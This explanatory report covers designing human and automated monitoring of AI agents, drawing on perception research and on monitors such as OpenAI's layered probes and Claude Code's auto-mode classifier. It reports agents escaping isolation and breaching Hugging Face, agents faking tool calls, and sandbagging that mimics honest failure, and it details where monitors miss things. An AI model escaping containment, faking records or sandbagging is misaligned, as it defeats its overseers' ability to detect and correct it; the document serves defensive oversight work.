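# Monitoring AI systems that exceed human ability, and designing the monitoring around what people notice

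## What the monitoring has to do, and why reading everything fails

Human oversight of an AI system means people watch what it does, recognise when something has gone wrong, and step in. A radiologist does this when she checks a report that an AI tool drafted on a head scan. So does an on-call engineer who gets an alert that a program has tried to leave its test environment. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) treat oversight as deliberate work that must be assigned to someone with the training and authority to intervene, and they judge its success by whether harm becomes rarer or less severe. The EU's AI Act requires human oversight for high-risk systems.

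The overseen system produces outputs or takes actions. The reviewer is the person who looks at a case and decides whether it is acceptable. Between them is usually an automated monitor, a program or second AI model that scores the overseen system's activity and raises flags.

All this works well enough while people can keep up with the machine, but they often can't keep up with AI agents, which carry out long tasks on their own using software tools. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) notes that, by the companies' own accounts, AI already writes three quarters or more of the new code at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), drawing on the legal scholars Crootof, Kaminski and Price, describes this as an awkward position because people are supposed to monitor the performance of systems whose purpose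 is to improve on human performance.

### Volume, speed and skill

Reviewers may be unable to check a system's work because there is too much of it, because the system acts too fast, or because they cannot judge it. A remedy for one of these problems is often useless against another.

The simplest problem is volume, because there can be too many items to read even when each is easy to judge. In July 2026, agents in a cybersecurity test at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counts about 1,200 agents, which exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. It also counts some 1,300 transcripts, which often ran to many millions of tokens each (a token is a word or a piece of one). Even if each transcript were only a million tokens long, a person reading at ordinary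 speed would need about fifty hours for one and some thirty working years for the whole set. The three investigators, two from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, had six days on site. They gave most of the reading to AI agents, which wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis and made errors that the team did not catch for some time.

As a smaller, hypothetical example, suppose a company's agents take 100,000 logged actions a day, of which 10 are harmful, and a reviewer needs three minutes to judge each action. Reading everything would take 5,000 hours a day, or 625 people working eight-hour shifts without breaks. In principle, more staff would solve this problem, though not the other two. But no company will hire 625 people to find ten harmful actions a day.

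Reading a sample takes less work than reading everything. Srikumar and Nguyen (2026), in *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here’s What It Will Take*, point to network security, where engineers stopped logging all traffic and began recording a sample, such as one packet in a thousand. At that rate the company's reviewers would read 100 actions a day in five hours, and would come across a harmful one about once every hundred days. A sample of that size shows how often common faults occur, but it is nearly worthless for catching rare ones. The volume of actions is therefore a reason to screen the whole record automatically, and to monitor more heavily where an error would do more harm. Srikumar and Nguyen contrast an agent that summarises meeting notes with one that runs compliance checks on a loan application.

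Speed is a separate problem, because even a system that takes only three actions a day can finish doing harm before a reviewer opens the case. OpenAI has published response times that are good by any ordinary standard. The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments* reports that in September 2026 the company's monitors took no more than 15 minutes to flag a model that had reached the internet from a supposedly isolated environment, and a person began reviewing the case three minutes later. A review that starts after 18 minutes can interrupt an intrusion that unfolds over days, but it is too late to stop a bank transfer or the deletion of a database.

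OpenAI also replayed the July incident with its newer monitors. They raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped, more than 30 hours before the breach of Hugging Face. Diario TI's *OpenAI* (2026) cautions that this is the company's own reconstruction, with no published independent validation.

Adding reviewers shortens the queue, but people still can't read at machine speed. It helps to change when an action takes effect. The system can hold certain actions until somebody approves them, or an automatic rule can halt the agent so that people can investigate afterward. Engineers can also confine the agent to a sandbox, a closed environment where mistakes do little damage, or make its actions reversible. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* places sandboxing and blocking safeguards alongside monitoring for roughly this purpose. Each of these measures gives up some of the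 speed that made the agent worth having, so a designer will want to reserve approval for the few kinds of action that nobody can undo.

Srikumar and Nguyen argue that monitoring is needed even with containment, because constraints assume people can predict the failures, while monitoring is there for the failures nobody predicted. The July agents lend this argument some support, since they were supposed to be isolated from one another.

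The third problem, skill, remains even when the reviewer has a whole afternoon for one case. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) gives the example of a person who must review more than 10,000 lines of complex code by a better programmer, which is also a volume problem. A pause does not help if the reviewer still cannot tell good from bad afterward. Ten reviewers may not help either if they all make the same mistake, because averaging does not remove systematic error.

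Scalable oversight (some writers call it amplified oversight) means methods that let people supervise, usually with AI help, systems whose work they could not judge unaided. The meaning has shifted over the years, and Bodkin and colleagues quote two definitions that show the change. In 2016, Amodei and colleagues defined the problem as how to make good use of limited human oversight in training. In 2022, Bowman and colleagues defined it as how to supervise systems that may outperform us on most of the skills a task needs. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) refers to less capable systems overseeing more capable ones, so by that wording the overseer need not be a person.

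The central idea of *Cognitive Science*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), is to reduce a hard judgement to easier ones that people can make reliably. An AI assistant might point the reviewer to the suspicious function in the code, or two strong models might argue opposite sides in front of a human judge. AISI is concerned with training, where human verdicts are used to shape the model. The same methods can help a reviewer decide whether to stop an agent, though the reviewer will have less time.

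Bodkin and colleagues argue that volume will overwhelm human oversight long before AI output exceeds what experts can understand. In leading open-source AI projects, they found more code and fewer human review comments per line, with far lower rates for automated accounts. Comments per line are only a proxy for attention, and a fall in them does not prove that more faults got through, but it is what one would expect if reviewers were running out of time. Bodkin and colleagues also know of no documented case of a frontier lab using a scalable oversight protocol in production. The difficulties also compound each other. *Law at the Speed of AI* cites a finding that oversight scales worst where work is easy to do but hard to verify, because such work piles up quickly and each piece takes a long time to check.

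### From record to action

Monitoring an agent takes five steps: recording what it does, automated screening, routing, human judgement and action. These steps are a more detailed version of the loop that Gaube and colleagues describe, in which overseers monitor, assess the risk, decide and intervene.

Every later step of monitoring depends on what the company logs. Srikumar and Nguyen imagine a bank whose agents take on new clients. Logging every model call, reasoning step and tool use would be impractically expensive, and the data is held by several firms that do not share it. Logs can also be false. METR estimates that over 7% of the transcripts it reviewed contained tool calls that the agents had deliberately faked, though all were small tests and easy to spot. Coverage matters more than either problem, because a monitor cannot catch anything in traffic it does not receive. The July incident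 began in evaluations where OpenAI had not switched on its monitors for misbehaviour, as Diario TI reports.

Automated screening then scores the record. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a working example with four layers. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*, the lowest layer is a set of activation probes, lightweight classifiers that check the model's internal activity for worrying patterns. They are set to miss less, which means some false alarms. When the probes flag something, an AI reviewer reads the recent conversation, reasoning and tool use. If the reviewer finds something suspicious, an investigative agent reconstructs the sequence of events and can run code to check the evidence. For sensitive work, a last automated stage compares the transcript with network logs before deciding whether to alert a person.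 Some of the most sensitive traffic skips the probes and goes straight to the AI reviewer.

Monitoring uses layers to keep costs down. Srikumar and Nguyen report that Anthropic's classifiers for policy violations once added 23% to the computing bill. Running a light check on all traffic, and the expensive analysis only on what that check flags, cut the added cost to about 1%.

Routing is the rule that decides, for each case, whether the human's or the AI's answer counts. A simple rule sends every flag to a person. A more ambitious one accepts the AI's answer where experience shows it to be better, and leaves the other cases to people. Their workload could be heavy, judging by cybersecurity, the closest existing work. Srikumar and Nguyen cite a figure of 71% of staff in security operations centres suffering burnout, amid thousands of alerts a day, many of them false.

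The last step is to act on what the monitoring finds, by correcting the output, halting the agent, escalating the problem or retraining the model. *Law at the Speed of AI* observes that monitoring finds problems but does not itself prevent them. Gaube and colleagues ask whether the overseer has the authority, skill, willingness and correct understanding of the situation needed to act, and whether any intervention would work in the time left. If the answer to either question is no, the company has made someone responsible for harm they have no means to stop.

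Reviewers, however good, can't catch harmful actions that screening never passes on to them, so the catch rates of the two steps multiply. If screening catches 90% of harmful actions and reviewers recognise 80% of those, the two steps together catch 72%.

### Hits, false alarms and the cost of a flag

Gaube and colleagues treat monitoring as a signal detection task, in which somebody searches for cues, gathers evidence, and intervenes when the evidence seems strong enough. These terms come from research on perception and apply to both human reviewers and automated monitors.

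The hit rate is the share of bad cases that the observer flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of harmless cases flagged. Prevalence is the share of bad cases among those the observer sees. In the invented company, it is 10 in 100,000.

If this company uses a monitor with a hit rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 1%, the monitor flags 9 of the 10 harmful actions and about 1,000 of the 99,990 harmless ones. The reviewers therefore receive about 1,009 flags a day, and fewer than one in a hundred is real. At three minutes each, the flags take about 50 hours to review. That is a hundredth of the time needed to read everything, but it still fills six full shifts. A reviewer who works without a break meets a harmful action roughly every five and a half hours, and such long harmless stretches make people more likely to miss a fault.

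The false alarms arise more because harmful actions are rare than because of any defect in the monitor. If there were 1,000 harmful actions a day, the same monitor would raise 1,890 flags, of which 900 would be true. A vendor who tests a monitor on a set with many harmful actions will honestly report that nearly half its flags are correct, but the buyer will find that only one flag in 112 is.

Two further terms separate how well an observer can tell the cases apart from how ready the observer is to raise a flag. Picture every case as giving off some amount of evidence of harm. Harmless cases form one bell curve along that scale and harmful cases form another, further up. The criterion is the point above which the observer raises a flag. Sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d prime", is the distance between the centres of the two curves in standard deviations:

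d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a proportion into the point on the standard bell curve with that share of the area below it. For the company's monitor, z(0.90) is 1.28 and z(0.01) is −2.33, so d′ is about 3.6. An observer who flags harmful and harmless cases at the same rate has a d′ of zero.

Changing the criterion raises or lowers both rates together without changing d′. The table shows three settings of the same monitor, all with a d′ of about 3.6.

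| Criterion | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Flags a day | Harmful actions flagged | Reviewer hours a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 70% | 0.1% | 107 | 7 | 5 |
| Middle | 90% | 1% | 1,009 | 9 | 50 |
| Lax | 99% | 10% | 10,009 | 9.9 | 500 |

Moving from the strict setting to the middle one takes about 22 hours of review for each additional harmful action caught. Moving from middle to lax takes around 500 hours. Whether that extra review is worthwhile depends on what the tenth action would do, and no formula settles it. A more sensitive monitor, with a d′ of about 4.4, could keep the 90% hit rate at a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, which would cut daily review time from 50 hours to between five and six.

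The formula assumes bell curves of equal width, and a real monitor's scores may not fit that assumption. When they don't, d′ changes with the criterion, and the trade-off doesn't follow the table as neatly. A buyer is better off asking for the hit rate at the false-alarm rate the company has the capacity to review.

The example assumes that the company has ten harmful actions a day. In practice the company would not know the total, because the flags show only how many true cases the monitor found, not how many it missed. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* acknowledges that monitors may miss misbehaviour and that rare failures may need prolonged observation. OpenAI's partial answer is to send the next layer a random 5% of the activity that its probes pass as harmless. For the company, this would add about 4,950 actions a day, which would take people nearly 250 hours to read, so an AI reviewer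 would have to do it. The sample would include a missed harmful action about once in twenty days, and the second check would still have to recognise it.

### What counts as a perceptual strength

The figure of three minutes per flag depends on what the reviewer sees and what people are good at seeing. Monitoring needs "perceptual strengths" in both a narrow and a broad sense. In the narrow sense, the term means what people notice at a glance, such as a sudden jump in a line on a chart or one odd item in a row of similar ones. In the broad sense, it covers what people judge reliably from the evidence in front of them, such as whether the file an agent cites contains the sentence it quotes, or whether an instruction permitted the action that followed. This distinction is similar to the one Gaube and colleagues draw between detecting a cue and interpreting it.

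A harmful line in a log rarely looks different from the lines around it, so most of the 1,009 flags need the broad kind of judgement. The reviewer has to find the instruction, the action and the result, and compare them. If the screen shows all three side by side, and each judgement then takes one minute instead of three with no loss of accuracy, reviewing the same flags would take about 17 hours a day.

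## Find out what people notice reliably and what they miss

Putting the instruction, the action and the result on one screen saves time only if the layout suits how the reviewer sees and remembers. Psychologists have measured many aspects of vision and memory, mostly using coloured letters, photographs and medical scans. Only two of the experiments below, one on trains and one on chatbot answers, had people judge the work of an AI system, or what they believed was one. The others tested different tasks, and their findings apply to monitoring AI to varying degrees.

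### What stands out at a glance

In a visual search experiment, people look for a target among other items and press a key when they know whether it is there. The researchers vary the number of items and time the answers. The search slope is the time each additional item adds. If the slope is nearly flat, people find the target about as fast among thirty items as among five, and psychologists say the target pops out. A steep slope suggests that people have to hunt for it.

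In *A Feature-Integration Theory of Attention*, Treisman and Gelade (1980) showed six people cards with 1, 5, 15 or 30 coloured letters. Apart from the target, every letter was a brown T or a green X. In some sessions people looked for a blue letter or an S, either of which differs from all the other letters in a single feature. In others they looked for a green T, which has the colour of the Xs and the shape of the brown Ts. When the target was present, each extra letter added 3.1 milliseconds to the search for the blue letter or S and 28.7 milliseconds to the search for the green T. With thirty letters on the card, people took about half a second to find the blue letter or S and about a second and a quarter to find the green T.

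When there was no green T, each letter added 67.1 milliseconds to the search time, roughly twice as much as when there was one. This would be expected if people check the letters one by one and stop at the target, since on average they find it halfway through. Treisman and Gelade concluded that people register single features across the whole scene at once, but must attend to one place at a time to work out which features belong together.

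The errors matter more to a reviewer than a delay of a second or two. People missed 8.2% of the green Ts among thirty letters, compared with 3.8% on the smaller cards. Two people went through 1,664 trials of the search, and even with that practice, the green T never began to pop out for them.

Most harmful lines in a log are hard to spot because they combine features that are each common in harmless lines. For example, an agent may routinely delete files and routinely work in the customer database, but deleting files in the customer database is harmful. Software can detect that combination and mark it in a colour used for nothing else, so reviewers shouldn't have to search for it.

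The colour has to be very different, though. When Treisman and Gelade asked people to find an ellipse that differed from the others only in size, and only slightly, some searches took three seconds, even though a single feature defined the target. When they used a green and a blue that were hard to tell apart, the time each extra letter added to the search for the green T rose to 55.1 milliseconds. People missed about a fifth of the targets among 36 letters, not counting two participants whom the researchers dropped for missing too many.

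People also notice what is present much more easily than what is missing. A circle with a line through it stands out among plain circles, but people have to search for a plain circle among circles with lines. They may therefore notice an extra step in an agent's record but overlook a missing one, such as the approval that should have come before a payment.

These results have held up better than the theory behind them. Pashler (1987) objected that large displays make people move their eyes, so the slopes may include time unrelated to shifting attention, and that the experiments show little about small displays. Steep slopes could also arise if people process all the items at once but with limited capacity. Treisman herself conceded in 1988 that the theory was too simple and wrong in some respects. Designers don't have to settle this, because people are slower and miss more on the harder search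 whichever explanation is right.

### Charts and averages

Colour is good for marking one odd item but poor for showing how large something is. Cleveland and McGill (1984), in *Graphical Perception*, asked people to estimate what percentage the smaller of two marked parts of a chart was of the larger. People did best when comparing positions along a common scale, such as the tops of two bars on the same axis. Their errors were between 1.4 and 2.5 times as large when they compared lengths with no shared baseline, such as segments in the middle of stacked bars, and nearly twice as large when they compared the angles of a pie chart.

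The full ranking starts with position on a common scale, followed by position on separate but identical scales; length, direction and angle; area; volume and curvature; and shading and colour saturation. The two experiments tested only position, length and angle, so the lower half of the ranking rests on theory and older work. Heer and Bostock (2010), in *Crowdsourcing Graphical Perception*, repeated the comparisons with people recruited online, added areas, and found much the same order. So an automated monitor's suspicion score is easier to read as a dot on a line than as a shade of red.

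People also take in averages quickly. Ariely (2001), in *Seeing Sets*, briefly showed people groups of circles in various sizes. They could judge fairly well how a test circle's size compared with the group's average, but could hardly tell whether that circle had been in the group. Myczek and Simons (2008), in *Better than Average*, argued that this doesn't require a special averaging ability, because people could get similar scores by looking at only a few of the circles.

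On either account, a glance at a hundred small charts can show that the agents as a group are making more errors today than yesterday. A glance is a bad way to find the one agent that has gone wrong, because one agent in a hundred barely changes the average and a quick sample will probably miss it.

### The expert's first impression

Some radiologists say they can tell a scan is abnormal before they have found anything in it. To test this, researchers showed breast X-rays to 55 radiologists and images of cervical cells to 38 cytologists, specialists who screen cells for disease. Participants saw each image for between a quarter of a second and two seconds, and half of the images were abnormal. The radiologists reached a d′ of about 1 and the cytologists about 1.2, where d′ measures how well someone distinguishes abnormal images from normal ones and zero is chance. People with no medical training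 scored close to zero on the shortest exposures.

All the cytologists and 15 of the radiologists then had to point to the abnormality on an empty outline of the image, and they did no better than chance, even though they had known something was wrong. Evans, Haygood and Cooper (2016), in *A half second glimpse often lets radiologists identify breast cancer cases*, found that radiologists could often tell that something was wrong even when the image showed the patient's other breast, so what they picked up can't have been a glimpse of the tumour.

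The effect extends beyond breast images. According to *Spotting lesions in thorax X-rays at a glance*, Kundel and Nodine showed decades ago that experienced radiologists who see a chest X-ray for a fifth of a second notice more than 70% of abnormalities.

A d′ of 1 indicates a real but weak ability to tell bad cases from harmless ones. With a neutral criterion, an observer at that level catches 69% of the bad cases and flags 31% of the harmless ones. To catch 90%, the same observer would have to flag about 61% of the harmless cases. Radiologists who read mammograms at their own pace reach a d′ of 2.5 to 3.

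Radiologists' first impressions are also inconsistent. In *Reliability of radiologists' first impression when interpreting a screening mammogram*, Gandomkar, Siviengphanom and colleagues (2023) had 39 readers rate the same 160 images twice, at least a month apart, after seeing each image for half a second each time. They measured agreement with a coefficient on which 1 is perfect and 0.6 is a common minimum for research. Only 13 of the 39 readers reached 0.6 when their own two sets of ratings were compared, and agreement between different readers was 0.31. Gandomkar and colleagues warn that a reader who gets no bad feeling from an image cannot rely on it being normal and should keep looking.

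The first impression is still worth using. *Global processing provides malignancy evidence complementary to the information captured by humans* concludes that it carries some evidence that careful reading lacks, based on 19 radiologists who rated 60 cases both after a brief flash of the image and in the ordinary way. A reviewer who feels uneasy about a case therefore has a reason to spend longer on it, though feeling fine about a case is little evidence that nothing is wrong.

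Beginners can learn some of this sense fairly quickly. In *Multiple expressions of "expert" abnormality gist in novices following perceptual learning*, 20 people with no medical training practiced briefly and then judged tissue images better than chance from a half-second view. In *Using global feedback to induce learning of gist of abnormality in mammograms*, Raat, Kyle-Davidson and Evans (2023) trained 15 novices over nine sessions, telling them only which category each image belonged to, and twelve improved. That feedback required someone to know the correct category of every practice image, and a company may not know the correct categories for its agents' transcripts.

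### Things nobody was looking for

In a well-known film, players in white shirts and black shirts pass basketballs, and viewers count the passes made by the white team. About half of the viewers fail to notice a person in a gorilla suit walk through the game. Psychologists call this inattentional blindness, which means missing something unexpected in plain view because one's attention is on another task.

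*The Invisible Gorilla Strikes Again* (Drew, Võ and Wolfe, 2013) tested whether experts are better at noticing unexpected things in their own field. Twenty-four radiologists searched lung scans for nodules, small growths that may be cancer. The researchers had inserted a picture of a gorilla 48 times the size of an average nodule into the last scan, and 83% of the radiologists did not see it. Eye tracking showed that most of those who missed the gorilla had looked straight at it. Showing that a reviewer scrolled past the harmful line in a transcript therefore doesn't prove that she noticed it.

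Missing a gorilla on a scan may not matter medically, so Williams, Drew and colleagues tested whether radiologists also miss abnormalities that occur in patients. According to the University of Utah, 50 radiologists checked seven chest scans for lung cancer, and the last scan also showed a large mass in the breast and an abnormal lymph node. Two-thirds missed the mass and a third missed the node. The abnormalities were easy to see when the instructions covered them. In a follow-up, the researchers asked 30 radiologists to look for a broader range of abnormalities, and only 3% missed the mass and 10% missed the node.

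The most useful of these experiments for oversight used text instead of pictures. In *Don't blink* (Kates, Perche and colleagues, 2021), 90 physicians had twelve minutes to read four written radiology reports, describe the abnormalities and suggest what to do next. One report contained a sentence that did not belong. For 44 of the physicians, it was a line from a television show, and 75% of them noticed it. For the other 46, it was a fluent, harmless-sounding medical sentence, placed in a description of bones and spine, saying that the patient's pupils reacted normally to light. The scan could not have shown this, but only 21.7% noticed the sentence.

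In an agent's record, a command that has nothing to do with the task will look like the commands around it, and reviewers will often miss it if they are checking for something else.

The exact rate in such studies is somewhat uncertain. Kates and colleagues did not ask the physicians directly whether they had seen anything odd, so some may have noticed the sentence and not written it down. Hults, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Inattentional blindness in medicine*, reviewed the medical research and found that many studies fall short of a strict test, in which the object is entirely unexpected, the main task can be done without noticing it, and the researchers ask people outright whether they saw it. People also miss things they do expect when those things are rare, which is a different problem with different remedies. But Hults and colleagues point out that the distinction makes no difference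 to a patient with a guidewire left in her chest.

The difference between searching for something and noticing the unexpected matters for hiring and training. Tests of attention and memory predict who will do well at many deliberate search tasks, but a meta-analysis of 38 articles, cited by Hults and colleagues, found that they hardly predict who will notice the unexpected. The evidence on experience is mixed. In a simulated traffic stop, 58% of police trainees and a third of experienced officers failed to see a gun on the dashboard. Among the physicians who read the radiology reports, seniority made no clear difference.

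A company therefore can't count on recruiting people who notice everything. Hults and colleagues suggest adding a review by people with different goals, to whom the overlooked information would be relevant. Two reviewers with the same checklist are likely to miss the same things. If one reviewer is checking whether an agent leaked customer data, a second could look for actions unrelated to the agent's assigned job.

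### Changes, memory and fluent prose

People are slow to see what has changed between two views when even a brief interruption separates them. In *To See or Not to See*, Rensink, O'Regan and Clark (1997) alternated a photograph with an altered copy, separated by a blank screen lasting less than a tenth of a second. People took about 11 seconds on average to find a change in something of marginal interest, and nearly 5 seconds when it was central to the scene. Without the blank they took about one second. Normally a change produces a flicker that draws the eye to it, but the blank makes the whole picture flicker. A reviewer who closes one version of a configuration file and opens the next gets the same kind of interruption, usually a longer one, and is much better off if software lists the differences.

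Memory limits make the comparison even harder. Luck and Vogel (1997), in *The Capacity of Visual Working Memory for Features and Conjunctions*, flashed coloured squares, hid them for about a second, then showed them again, sometimes with one colour changed. People were nearly perfect with up to three squares and got steadily worse from four onward. Cowan (2001), in *The Magical Number 4 in Short-Term Memory*, argued for a limit of about four items more generally.

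Experience helps to some extent, because people can hold a familiar group of things in mind as one item, as a programmer may do with a whole standard routine. But suppose an agent's four-hundredth action is wrong because of an instruction at the start, which a later message relaxed and a third partly restored. The reviewer has to remember all three messages while reading the action, so it helps to keep the relevant passages in view.

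Readers also tend to take ease of reading as a sign of truth. In *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth*, Reber and Schwarz (1999) showed people statements such as "Osorno is in Chile" in colours that were easy or hard to read against the background. People judged the easy ones true somewhat more often. The effect was small, and most reviewers will have more to go on than these participants did. The tendency is still awkward for oversight, because language models write easy prose whether or not they are right.

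Steyvers and colleagues (2025), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, studied a situation closer to a reviewer's. People saw a language model's answers to multiple-choice questions, with explanations of different lengths, and estimated how likely each answer was to be correct. Longer explanations made people more confident in the answers, although the answers were no more accurate. A long, orderly account of why an action was safe may also make a reviewer too confident. She would do better to check a specific claim in it, such as that all the tests passed, against the test results.

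### Judging machine errors by human difficulty

When people see a machine make a mistake, they tend to ask whether they would have made it too. Müller (2025), in *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation*, measured how this affects the way they judge the machine. In each of three experiments, 33 laypeople watched 48 short image sequences showing people walking, standing or lying near railway tracks. Red highlights marked everyone an AI had supposedly detected, but Müller had placed them by hand. Participants rated the AI's performance from 0 to 100.

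In the first experiment, people gave sequences with perfect detection an average rating of 95.0. The rating fell to 66.2 when the AI missed somebody who was hard to see, for instance because of distance or partial concealment. It was a further 12 points lower, at 53.9, when the AI missed somebody in plain sight, whom people would have had no trouble seeing themselves.

Müller cautions that either of two other differences could account for part of the 12-point gap. People who were hard to see were often farther away, so the train might still have had time to brake. They also tended to be hard to see at the start of a sequence, so the AI seemed merely late in finding them. With the obvious misses, it often seemed to lose somebody it had already found, which looks worse. But other research that Müller cites also found that people distrust a detector, and underestimate how reliable it is, after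 it fails on images that look easy to them.

An AI system can fix a difficult fault in a database and still copy a file name wrong. With a human colleague, a supervisor can reasonably check the database work and skip the file name, because someone who can fix the fault can surely copy a name. A reviewer who relies on the same sense of difficulty with an AI system will check the part it does well and skip the part where it fails. She may also write off a system that is very reliable overall because of one silly error. She needs a record of where this system has failed before, because her own experience of the task can't show her this.

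Danger had an even stronger effect than difficulty. Müller told participants that the AI could only detect people and could not assess risk. But when the AI missed a hard-to-see person in the first experiment, the average rating was 36.3 if the person was on the tracks close to the train and 81.9 if the person was far away and off the tracks. In the second experiment, people rated false alarms more leniently than misses (78.8 against 65.3), but the difference disappeared when the missed person was farther from the train.

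Attending to danger is right for a reviewer who must decide whether to stop a train, but it spoils a measurement of how well a detector works, because the score then depends on where people happened to be standing. A company that wants to know both whether to stop the train and how well the detector works should ask two separate questions.

Ratings also depend on how much the reviewer judges at once. Müller had participants rate each image and then the whole sequence. For obvious misses, single images had an average rating of 69.0 and whole sequences 53.9, apparently because a few bad moments lowered the overall rating. Reviewers who grade an agent's actions one at a time may likewise be more lenient than those who grade the entire run. Müller's participants were not railway or AI experts, who might have judged differently, but the main pattern held in all three experiments.

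### From pictures to logs and code

The human weaknesses in this evidence probably carry over to AI oversight better than the strengths. Inattentional blindness has already turned up in written reports. Memory limits apply to anything a reviewer has to keep in mind, and a long transcript gives them more to remember.

People's strengths at noticing things depend on conditions that logs and code rarely meet. A reviewer can see a whole scan at once, but perhaps only fifty lines at a time of a transcript that runs to several thousand. Harmful lines in a log look much like the rest, so they don't stand out until software marks them. Reasoning text is similar, since a sentence containing a plan to deceive can have the same grammar and tone as the sentences around it.

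Radiologists also learn to sense abnormality from many thousands of broadly similar images, whereas an agent's logs can look different with the next model or tool. An experienced reviewer may well develop a feel for transcripts, but none of the glimpse experiments used text or code, so a designer shouldn't count on it. Half the images in the experiment on radiologists and cytologists were abnormal, a far larger share than reviewers of flagged actions are likely to see.

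| What people do well or badly | When it holds | What it implies for a monitor | Measured on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spot a single odd feature | The feature is present, and clearly different from everything around it | Have software mark the harmful combination | Coloured letters and shapes |
| Compare positions on a shared scale | The values share an axis | Show scores as positions, not as shades | Charts |
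| Take in the average of many items | A rough impression is enough | Use it to spot a general drift, not one bad agent | Circles |
| Sense that something is abnormal | The observer has long practice or training, and the whole image is visible | Let unease prolong a review, but never let its absence end one | Medical images |
| Miss unexpected things | Attention is on a different target | Give a second reviewer a different question | Films, scans, written medical reports |
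| Miss changes between views | Something interrupts the view | Have software list the differences | Photographs |
| Lose track of several facts | There are more than three or four separate items | Keep the relevant evidence in view | Coloured squares |
| Trust fluent or lengthy text | The reader does not check the content | Check a claim against the evidence for it | Short statements, AI answers |
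| Judge machine errors by human difficulty | The system fails where people would not | Choose what to check from the system's own record of failures | Simulated AI for trains |

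## Screen the record with automated monitors

The invented company's agents take 100,000 actions a day, and its reviewers will look at only a few of them. An automated monitor can choose those few based on what the agent did, what it wrote while working out what to do, or the numbers inside the model as it ran. Companies often combine these sources because each reveals different faults and takes a different amount of effort to check.

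### Reading actions and outputs

An action monitor is usually a language model with written rules about what the agent may not do. Its input is the user's request, the agent's tool calls and their results, and the agent's answer.

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, has such a monitor. The agent originally asked for permission before running a command or changing a file, but Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that people stopped paying close attention to what they approved. In auto mode, a classifier decides instead. gu-log (2026) lists more than twenty default rules, which cover destroying or leaking data, weakening security, crossing trust boundaries, and bypassing review or affecting other people. Users can specify which domains and code repositories count as internal and add exceptions.

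BestHub's *What Problem Does Claude Code’s Auto Mode Actually Solve?* describes the classifier's two stages. A fast filter answers with a single token and is set to block too much. A slower check then looks only at what the filter blocked, and reasons before it answers. The company chooses the threshold at which a monitor's numeric score becomes a flag, whereas the criterion for a one-word answer depends largely on how the monitor's instructions are worded. Producing one word takes little compute, though the model still has to read the input.

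Hyrax reports that in a test by Anthropic, human testers stopped 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%), while this classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* adds that the classifier's block rate stayed flat regardless of session length.

It did far worse in a stress test described in BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, whose 128 scenarios varied in how much an action would affect, how risky the environment was, and other factors. The monitor blocked 27 of the 142 actions that went beyond the agent's authority (19%) and 22 of the 111 acceptable ones (20%), which is a d′ of about zero. Claude Opus labelled the actions, with human verification, so some labels may be debatable. Even so, a buyer shouldn't expect a hit rate measured on one set of cases to hold on another.

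OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that highly destructive actions are usually incriminating enough for an action monitor to flag. But if a model sandbags, meaning it deliberately does badly on a safety test, its actions can look just like an honest failure. A monitor can also lack context. Some requests to OpenAI's models carry no lasting conversation identifier, so the company's monitor checks each one but cannot link them into a complete record.

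### Supervising a run as it happens

*ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) tested whether AI supervisors could correct other AI agents in time while those agents did office work at a simulated online retailer. The agents issued refunds, handled product recalls and corrected stock records. The tasks contained traps, such as an outdated policy or an important memo with a dull title.

Before each irreversible action, such as a refund or an email, the supervisor received the run so far and the proposed action. It could let the action proceed or replace it, but could intervene only once per run. It was not told how the run would end. Of the 87 runs, 62 would have failed without intervention and 25 would have succeeded.

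Because the simulation was deterministic, Canale and Soulis could restore the exact state before an intervention. They let the agent continue five times from the supervisor's action and five times from its own original one, then compared the success rates. Without that comparison, the supervisor would get credit for runs in which the agent would have recovered anyway. For each run with an intervention, the score was:

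net damage prevented = success rate after the supervisor's action − success rate after the original action − 5 points

The five points are a charge for interrupting. A run without an intervention scored zero.

| Supervisor | Net damage prevented, all runs | Failing runs with an intervention | Gain on failing runs, before the charge | False alarms on succeeding runs | Tokens written per check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
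| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 29.1 points | 59 of 62 | 45.5 points | 2 of 25 | 5,906 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 27.5 points | 62 of 62 | 43.5 points | 3 of 25 | 8,660 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 21.7 points | 61 of 62 | 35.5 points | 1 of 25 | 1,732 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 19.7 points | 62 of 62 | 32.9 points | 8 of 25 | 1,766 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 18.1 points | 62 of 62 | 30.6 points | 3 of 25 | 1,008 |

All five supervisors intervened on at least 95% of the failing runs but rescued far fewer, so hit rate alone overstates how much they helped. GPT-6.1 Sol intervened on every failing run and helped least. It tended to step in early, and 81% of its interventions made the agent read a document or an order rather than redo the action, so the agent could still make its mistake later.

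The same model did much better with hindsight, when Canale and Soulis showed it the complete failed runs, told it that they had failed and asked for one correction. Its corrections then gained 45.2 points, compared with 30.6 when it supervised live. Only one of the four models they tested in both roles showed a clear gap, so the gap may be peculiar to that model. Still, a company that picks a supervisor for its good explanations of past incidents could pick one that supervises poorly live.

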